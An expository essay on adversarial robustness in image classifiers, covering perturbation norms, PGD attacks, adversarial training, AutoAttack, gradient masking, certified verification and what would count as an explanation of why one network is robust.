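# Why a particular neural network is robust: explaining robustness rather than measuring it

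## What it means for a trained network to be robust

Robustness is the degree to which a neural network's output stays correct when its input changes in a specified way. The change may be sensor noise, fog, a switch from the photographs in the training data to drawings, or a pattern that an attacker computed to cause a mistake. Interest grew after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores would misclassify a photograph after an alteration too small for a person to see. Researchers have since developed demanding tests of robustness and training methods that produce networks able to pass many of them, but they usually cannot say which properties of such a network make it pass.

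### A classifier is a fixed function

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a function $f_\theta$ that maps an input vector $x$ to one of $C$ labels. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, often many millions of numbers, and the function is fixed once training ends. To classify an input, the network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

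Each possible image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. The classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is where those regions meet. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with a single input number. It fits a linear classifier to five training points, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. The fitted boundary falls at about 0.695, and all five points get the right label. But the point at 0.7 is only about 0.005 from the boundary, whereas the point at 0.4 could move by almost 0.3 before its label changed. Accuracy does not measure this difference. Distances to the boundary also vary in an image classifier, but the space has thousands of dimensions, and nobody can draw the boundary or write down a usable formula for it.

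A trained network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The layer's representation of an input is the vector of numbers, called activations, that it produces for that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network uses, such as a curved edge or a furry texture. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's representation, and the feature is strongly present when the vector extends far along that direction. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

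### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong although the right answer has not changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the case of a panda photograph: the network names the original correctly and misnames a copy that looks identical to a person. Formally, if $x$ has the correct label $y$ and $f_\theta(x)=y$, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when

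$$f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that a test allows. The subscript $p$ indicates the norm, the rule for measuring the perturbation's size.

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change by as much at the same time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tied this norm to the precision of digital images. A camera that stores eight bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not depend on differences that small.

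The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 would let an attacker shift one of those numbers by half its full range, or all of them by about 0.009 each, a little over two steps on the 255-step scale. The $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 forbids the large change to one number but allows a small change to every number with an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, so each budget allows some changes that the other forbids.

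Izza and Marques-Silva call a classifier locally robust at an input if every point within the budget gets the same label as that input. A certificate is a mathematical proof of this for one input. A classifier can be locally robust at an input it misclassifies, whereas robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Izza and Marques-Silva also define a global version, which requires local robustness at every point of the input space. With continuous inputs, no classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy it, because two points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify which inputs it covers.

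Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that random noise must have very large variance to fool most networks, while a tiny adversarial perturbation exists for virtually any image. The decision boundary is far from the image in most directions but very close in a few, and an attacker needs to find only one of those few.

### Projected gradient descent

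The standard way to find such a direction is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs the network's loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. PGD holds the weights still and raises the loss by changing the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this procedure for an $L_\infty$ budget:

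1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: if a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value.
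5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the random start sets the value to 125. If the gradient stays positive, the first step raises the value to 127. The second raises it to 129, which the projection reduces to 128, and it stays there. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, which takes less computation but misses adversarial examples that several smaller steps find.

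PGD can stop at a local maximum, so failing to find an adversarial example for an image does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based methods would do little better, though it cannot rule out a rare, isolated maximum. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies PGD to the image input of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two more recent models that answer questions about pictures, and reports that the attack lowers the accuracy of both.

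### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training data. Mądry and colleagues look instead for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The perturbations have to be recomputed throughout training because one that fooled the network with earlier weights may not fool it after an update.

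On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images. At large budgets, networks trained only on one-step attacks showed no resistance to PGD. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%.

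### Distribution shift

Inputs also change without an attacker. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates natural shifts, which are unmodified images from a different source, from synthetic ones, which researchers make by altering existing images. (It counts adversarial perturbations as synthetic shifts, a broader use of "distribution shift" than the one here.) *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) defines distribution shift more narrowly. For a street-sign classifier built for one country, it treats a rare snowstorm as an unlikely draw from the same distribution, and a move to a country with different signs and another language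 as a true shift.

A network that withstands attacks may not withstand shifts. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for two architectures. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints, ImageNet-A holds photographs that an earlier network misclassified, and ImageNet-R holds art and cartoons. The pre-trained network was first trained on a larger collection of 14 million images.

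| Network and training | Ordinary photographs | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 77.3 | 19.1 | 5.1 | 38.7 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-101, adversarial | 70.4 | 11.8 | 3.7 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | 84.3 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 53.5 | 40.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained | 86.6 | 30.6 | 59.8 | 64.2 | 49.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 59.4 | 45.1 |

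*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adversarially trained ResNet-101 correctly classifies 42.2% of photographs under a strong attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, but does far worse on sketches with no attack. Conversely, the pre-trained ConvNeXt-L beats its adversarially trained counterpart on every shift in the table but does worse under attack. Adversarial training raises both architectures' scores on art and cartoons, raises only ConvNeXt-L's on sketches, and lowers both on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

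Taori and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.05) across 204 ImageNet classifiers between better-than-expected accuracy under PGD and better-than-expected accuracy on ImageNetV2, where "expected" means predicted from a network's ordinary accuracy. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. Attack robustness did carry over to neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly from one another, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on them than the ordinary version. The evidence is mixed for artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports that networks with more errors under attack also tend to have more errors under corruption. But this correlation across networks does not predict how one training method will affect one network. For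 example, in Liu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's corruption score from 55.4 to 40.7.

Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator for pictures that two of them confidently labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures selected to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance level, while the majority vote of other people predicted those choices about 86% of the time. The search did not force this result, because in a simulation where people's judgements followed a network's own predictions, that network scored above 85%. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers within a small distance of natural photographs, and these pictures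 lay outside that distance, so the networks had not failed at what they were trained to do.

Drenkow and colleagues call robustness "a relative, rather than absolute, measure of model performance". A usable claim therefore specifies the type of change, its size, and the inputs it applies to. For example, "This network is robust to $L_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet test photographs" can be checked, but it doesn't establish robustness on sketches, or even to perturbations measured in other norms. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that training against $L_\infty$ attacks may leave a network vulnerable to attacks under the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

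### The question about a single network

Suppose, then, that a finished network passes a test of this kind. What about that network makes it pass?

Why a particular network is robust is a different question from why adversarial examples exist at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by linearity. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the sum shifts by 1.0, although no single input changes noticeably. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to ordinary training, which fits simple features first and neglects the more complex ones that would be robust. Both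 accounts explain why fragility is common. A robust network has just as many inputs as a fragile one, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference between them.

How to make a network robust is a separate question, and adversarial training is a working answer to it. But saying that a network was adversarially trained describes its history and doesn't explain why it is robust. The min-max formula specifies what the weights must achieve but not how, and two training runs might achieve it by different means. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary and adversarial training start from the same architecture and the same photographs. Ordinary training produces a network with higher accuracy but, as is usual, very little resistance to attack, while the adversarially trained network still classifies 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. The two networks carry out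 the same sequence of operations on an image and differ only in their weights, so whatever makes the second one resist attack is in those weights and the function they compute.

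## What measuring a network's robustness tells us

Researchers measure a network's robustness in three ways. They can attack it and count the images it still classifies correctly, try to prove that no attack within a given size limit could succeed, or, if the network is very small, compute the exact size of the smallest change that alters each answer. These measurements can show that one network is more robust than another, but they seldom show why. Linear classifiers are an exception, because their weights both determine the measurement and explain it.

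### A classifier simple enough to explain

Suppose a classifier takes a pair of numbers $x$ as input, computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, and outputs one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Let $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(1,1)$, so the score is 7. To change the label, an attacker has to lower the score to zero.

Under the $L_2$ norm, the most efficient direction is directly against the weights. Each unit of distance then lowers the score by the length of $w$, which is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore

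$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{7}{5}=1.4 .$$

It moves the input to $(0.16,-0.12)$, where the score is $0.48-0.48=0$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the attacker can lower both coordinates by $\varepsilon$ at once, which lowers the score by $(3+4)\varepsilon=7\varepsilon$. The smallest sufficient change is therefore $7/7=1$, which moves the input to $(0,0)$.

A classifier with weights $(6,1)$ also gives $(1,1)$ a score of 7 and has an $L_\infty$ distance of 1, but its $L_2$ distance is only $7/\sqrt{37}$, about 1.15. This is because it puts most of its weight on one input, where an $L_2$ attacker can concentrate nearly all of the perturbation. By the same reasoning, the even weights $(3.5, 3.5)$ should have a slightly larger $L_2$ distance than $(3,4)$, and they do, at about 1.41.

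For a deep network, the formula above can give the wrong distance. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, the network behaves like a linear classifier, and the formula can be applied to its effective weights. But the attacker's change may switch some units. Take a network with one input and the score $4-x-3\max(0,x-1)$. At $x=0$ the score is 4 and falls by 1 each time $x$ increases by 1, so the formula puts the boundary at a distance of 4. Once $x$ passes 1, however, the last term switches on, and the score falls four times as fast and reaches zero at $x=1.75$.

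With $n$ such units, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, each with its own effective weights. For 300 units, a tiny network by current standards, that is about $10^{90}$. The effective weights at one image describe what the network does very close to that image, but may not describe what it does at the boundary or at another image. Researchers therefore have to measure the distance to the boundary in other ways.

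### Attacks give an upper bound

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of test images that have no adversarial example within the budget, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the true share is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, which means no known method is fast in every case.

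How close the bound comes to the truth depends on the attack. With PGD, the tester has to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice the size of the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
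2. The same procedure with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels one after another.
3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, looks only at the network's scores, and keeps the changes that help.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published networks whose output involves no randomness. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. In 48 cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of them. One network for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

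RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry and also records any stronger result found with another attack. In 2021, its best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 66.56% under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 networks in that category, published between 2018 and 2024. The best of them correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the averages are 87.49% and 53.44%. On average, these networks are still 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

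Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the attacks that use gradients, which is odd because gradients give an attacker more information. They ran Square Attack again on the same network from 30 random starts instead of one, and its measured robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

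### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks sometimes fail because the gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples are plentiful. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the scale of a network's scores alone can cause it.

If a network with two labels scores the correct label 10 higher than the other, the wrong label gets a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. PGD usually works with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, and the gradient of this loss shrinks in proportion to the wrong label's probability. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the lead to 1,000, and $e^{-1000}$ is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then zero as well, so PGD has no direction to move in. But the rescaling doesn't change which score is largest, so the network gives every image the same label as before and is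 exactly as robust.

Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 81.30% of unaltered images. Their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. That is far above 59.53%, the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network in their comparison under the full AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ budget. The four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced the published network's accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing all its scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. The second loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another, so any common factor cancels.

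Masking can happen unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two kinds of network trained on voting data, SimpleCNN and ResNet-20. After training, the networks often gave one label a probability of exactly 1, and the limits of the computer's number format made the gradients zero. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists other causes, such as operations that have no gradient and random steps that make the gradient noisy. It also identifies a subtler kind of failure that standard checks for these causes can miss.

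Testers can run some practical checks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a robust network should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches from a weak attack to a strong one. It also suggests a test in which accuracy should fall to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If the network still classifies some images correctly, the attack has failed. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, compares attacks that use the network's weights with attacks that use only its outputs before it runs a full evaluation.

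A tester can also design an attack for one particular defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) does this for defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. The accuracy of one, called Hyperprior, collapsed under attacks that worked around its missing gradients. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy. The attack that used its true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest, which suggests that those gradients were informative. At a budget of 16/255, though, an attack with substitute gradients sometimes did better, so some gradient masking may occur at that size.

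The same question applies to the current record on RobustBench. It uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that removes small deviations of an activation from its average and also blocks the gradient within that range. As a check, *MeanSparse* applies Square Attack, which needs no gradient, to a smaller network. Accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% without the method to 61.49% at the strongest setting, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.59% to 82.85%. This is good evidence that the improvement is not only masking. It is weaker evidence of the final level of robustness, because Square Attack on its own is often weak. It left the network of Mądry and colleagues at 53.10%, nine points above the result of the full AutoAttack.

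Masking matters for explaining robustness as well as for measuring it. If a network passes a test because rounding made the attack fail, its decision boundary may be as close to the inputs as ever. Someone who looked for the features that made the network robust would be trying to explain robustness it doesn't have.

### Certificates give a lower bound

A certificate covers every change within the budget, including those that no attack has tried. Certificates usually come from bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range of values each input can take, then works out the range for each unit, layer by layer, until it has limits on the scores. If these limits guarantee that the correct label scores highest, the network is provably robust at that input.

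The difficulty is that the ranges grow too wide. Take a network with one input and the score

$$s(x)=1.5-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x),$$

where the label is correct as long as $s$ is positive. Suppose the budget lets $x$ vary from −1 to 1. Each of the two maximum terms lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, and the proof fails. The network is in fact robust, because the two terms can never be large at the same time. Interval arithmetic has lost that information.

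*Linear* bound propagation keeps some of it by recording how each limit depends on the input. Over this range, $\max(0,x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\max(0,-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two limits, $x$ cancels and the sum is 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, which proves robustness.

In deep networks the linear limits can also be too loose, so verifiers add a search method called branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, such as $x\ge 0$ and $x\le 0$, in which a particular unit is definitely on or definitely off. In this example one of the terms is zero in each case, and even interval arithmetic gives 0.5. But each split can double the number of cases, and a large network may need many splits.

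If the verifier runs out of time on an image, it hasn't shown whether the network is robust there. The share of images with certificates is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Sometimes the two bounds are close. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier trained to be easy to verify. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a verifier had certified 93.32% of test images, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart.

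The gap between tested and proven robustness is often very large for networks that weren't trained with verification in mind. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained networks with 100 hidden units on small pictures of clothing and of traffic signs. When they sampled random points within the budget, at least 98% met the definitions of robustness they checked this way. For the ordinarily trained networks, a verifier could prove robustness at no more than 1.5% of test images.

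A network's robustness score also depends on which property "robust" refers to. Casadio and colleagues trained one clothing network to limit how fast its output could change relative to its input. The verifier proved that the label would stay correct throughout the budget for 34.0% of test images. It proved that the output would stay within a fixed distance of the original output for all of them. It could not prove for any of them that the change in output would stay in proportion to the change in input, which was the condition used in training.

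### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verification tools since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. The problems include ones about image classifiers, aircraft controllers and power grids. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

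It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

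The people who propose the problems choose ones that are hard but not hopeless, so these totals do not mean that tools can verify 94% of the networks in use. For example, the two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and the budget for them is only 1/255. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to just one pixel.

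The organisers also supplied networks trained specifically for certification. The best of these for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 classifies 83.54% of unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the test images and failed to decide another 6.58% within 1,000 seconds per image, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. At 8/255, a network of the same design has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%, with 1.34% of images undecided. The RobustBench record at this budget is far higher, at 75.28%, but that figure comes from attacks and is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

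A certificate is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Rounding adds some uncertainty, since verifiers usually model networks with exact arithmetic, while the networks themselves run on approximate arithmetic. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check. Whether such a proof can also help a person understand the network is a separate question for the theory of explanation.

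### Two digit classifiers with exact measurements

For very small networks, researchers can close the gap between the bounds. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) does this for two classifiers that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 2.

The images have 16 × 16 pixels, each either black or white. Both networks apply a 3 × 3 filter and then a 2 × 2 filter, each moving two positions at a time, and combine the resulting 3 × 3 grid into a single output. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with smooth activations and then replaced these with step functions, so every unit outputs 0 or 1. The two networks' training differed only in the seed, which determines the random starting weights.

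With black and white pixels, the natural measure of a perturbation is the number of pixels it flips. An image's robustness is the smallest number of flips that changes the network's label. Because every unit outputs 0 or 1, the network is a logical function of 256 yes-or-no inputs. Shi and colleagues converted this function, without approximation, into a decision diagram, a compact form that lets a computer count the images with a given property without listing them.

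The count starts with all images that the network labels "1". The first round keeps those that would still get this label after any single flip, and the images it removes have a robustness of 1. The second round keeps those whose single-flip neighbours were all kept in the first round, and the images it removes have a robustness of 2. The rounds continue until no images are left. Repeating the process for the label "2" then gives the robustness of all $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possible images.

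| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |
| Nodes in the decision diagram | 1,298 | 203 |

The networks' accuracies differ by 1.25 points, but changing the first network's answer takes, on average, more than three times as many pixel flips as changing the second's. That average is over all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. On actual digits the first network's advantage is smaller but still considerable, at 4.47 flips against 2.61. For some test images of each digit, flipping one well-chosen pixel changes the second network's answer.

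These numbers don't depend on weak attacks or loose bounds. Shi and colleagues had a complete description of both functions, yet they give no reason for the gap. Both networks had the same architecture, training data and training method, so the difference came from the seed. But the seed only set the starting weights, and knowing it doesn't show which property of the final weights made the first network harder to fool. The second network has a much smaller decision diagram, which might suggest that it relies on fewer patterns of pixels, but Shi and colleagues do not test this.

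The same method can give exact reasons for single decisions. Shi and colleagues studied a third network, which separates 0 from 1 with an accuracy of 98.74%. For one image of a 0, they found three white pixels that guarantee the output "0" as long as they stay white, whatever happens to the other 253. The researchers then filled in the other pixels to draw a 1, and the network still output "0", which was now wrong. Proving that the label stays the same therefore proves robustness only if the correct answer stays the same too.

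### New inputs, new attacks and new networks

A robustness measurement can support some predictions through ordinary statistics, without an explanation of why the network is robust. If a network has a robust accuracy of 75% on 10,000 randomly chosen test images, and nobody tuned it on those images, its robust accuracy under the same attack on further images from the same source will probably be within about one percentage point of that. This estimate does not identify which new images the network will misclassify under attack, and it does not extend to images from other sources. A certificate that the network is robust on one photograph does not prove that it is robust on another.

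Language models present a similar problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude directly on cases like those in a test of the model's behaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. The better scores were real but were evidence only about situations like those in the test.

A valid certificate holds against every attack within the budget, including those that nobody has invented yet. Failed attacks are weaker evidence of robustness, though the evidence is stronger if the attacks were varied and the testers tried hard. A network that has withstood years of attacks deserves more confidence than a new one, but a first estimate can be far too high, as the drop from 52.4% to 7.40% shows. Neither certificates nor failed attacks tell us how a network handles attacks outside the budget.

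For new networks, the measurements support only generalisations about training methods. Adversarial training has produced robust networks many times, so it will probably do so again. But the two digit classifiers were trained by the same method and differed greatly in robustness. We can predict how robust a linear classifier will be from its weights, without testing it. If Shi and colleagues trained another digit classifier from a third seed, they would have to measure its robustness.

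## What would count as an explanation of robustness

Shi and colleagues could say exactly how many pixel flips each of their digit classifiers withstands, but not why one withstands more than the other. "Why is this network robust?" can be a question about origin (what in its training produced the robustness), structure (what in its present weights sustains it), or comparison (why this network is robust when a similar one is not). Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe pragmatic philosophical accounts of explanation, on which no explanation is best in every context. How good an answer is depends partly on the alternatives the questioner has in mind.

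### One network, several answers

Take an invented network with two inputs and the score

$$s(x_1,x_2)=x_1-4\max(0,\,x_2-t).$$

The label is positive when $s$ is above zero. The second term stays at zero until $x_2$ passes the threshold $t$. The correct label for the input $(1, 0.2)$ is positive. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can at worst lower $x_1$ to 0.5 and raise $x_2$ to 0.7.

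Suppose ordinary training leaves $t$ at 0.3. The score is 1 on the unaltered input, but under attack it falls to $0.5-4\times0.4=-1.1$, and the label changes. Adversarial training starts from the same weights. The attacked inputs repeatedly activate the second term, which raises the loss, so the updates increase $t$, say to 0.8. The same attack now leaves the second term at zero, so the score is 0.5 and the label stays the same.

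The network's robustness originated in training, where attacked inputs raised its threshold. Structurally, the network is robust because $x_1$ starts further from zero than the attacker can move it and the second term stays inactive for every perturbation within the attack budget. The threshold alone explains why this network is robust and the ordinarily trained one is not, because the two are otherwise identical. A third network also has a threshold of 0.8 but subtracts a constant 0.6 from the score, so it scores 0.4 on the unaltered input and −0.1 under attack. The constant, not the threshold, explains why this network is less robust than the first, since both have the same threshold.

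An engineer could also have typed in 0.8 by hand, and the network would have exactly the same structure despite its different history. Similarly, the random seed explains only how the two digit classifiers came about.

### Four tests

On the interventionist account, one of several that philosophers have proposed, an explanation differs from a mere description by showing what the outcome depends on. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, argues that a good explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions, which means it lets us work out how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a formula that relates a plant's height to the water and fertilizer it receives. The formula is far from a law of nature and contains an unknown error term, but it still explains the height if it correctly predicts how much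 the height would change under at least some changes in water and fertilizer.

The threshold in the invented network works the same way. For a threshold $t$ below 0.7, the score under attack is $0.5-4(0.7-t)$, which is positive only when $t$ exceeds 0.575. Someone could therefore lower it from 0.8 to 0.6 without losing robustness at this input, but not to 0.55.

Any proposed explanation can therefore be tested by changing the property it cites and checking whether the robustness changes. The threshold passes this test, but the size of the scores does not, because multiplying every score by 100 leaves every label unchanged. Size would fail even if robust networks happened to have smaller scores than fragile ones. The test is harder to apply to a large network, where researchers can rarely change one property alone. Retraining the network to alter that property changes millions of weights,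 and any of those changes might be responsible for the result.

An explanation also must not restate the measurement. Saying that the network is robust because the decision boundary is more than 0.5 away does restate it, since that is what robustness at this input means. The threshold meets the requirement because anyone can read it from the weights before running an attack.

An explanation should also predict results on attacks or networks that were not used to find it. The threshold came from thinking about $L_\infty$ attacks, but together with the other weights it also determines the $L_2$ distance to the boundary, which is about 0.82 when $t$ is 0.8 and 0.34 when $t$ is 0.3. An $L_2$ attack could check both figures. Any explanation of why the CIFAR-10 network was so robust would have failed this test, because the network's measured robust accuracy collapsed under stronger attacks.

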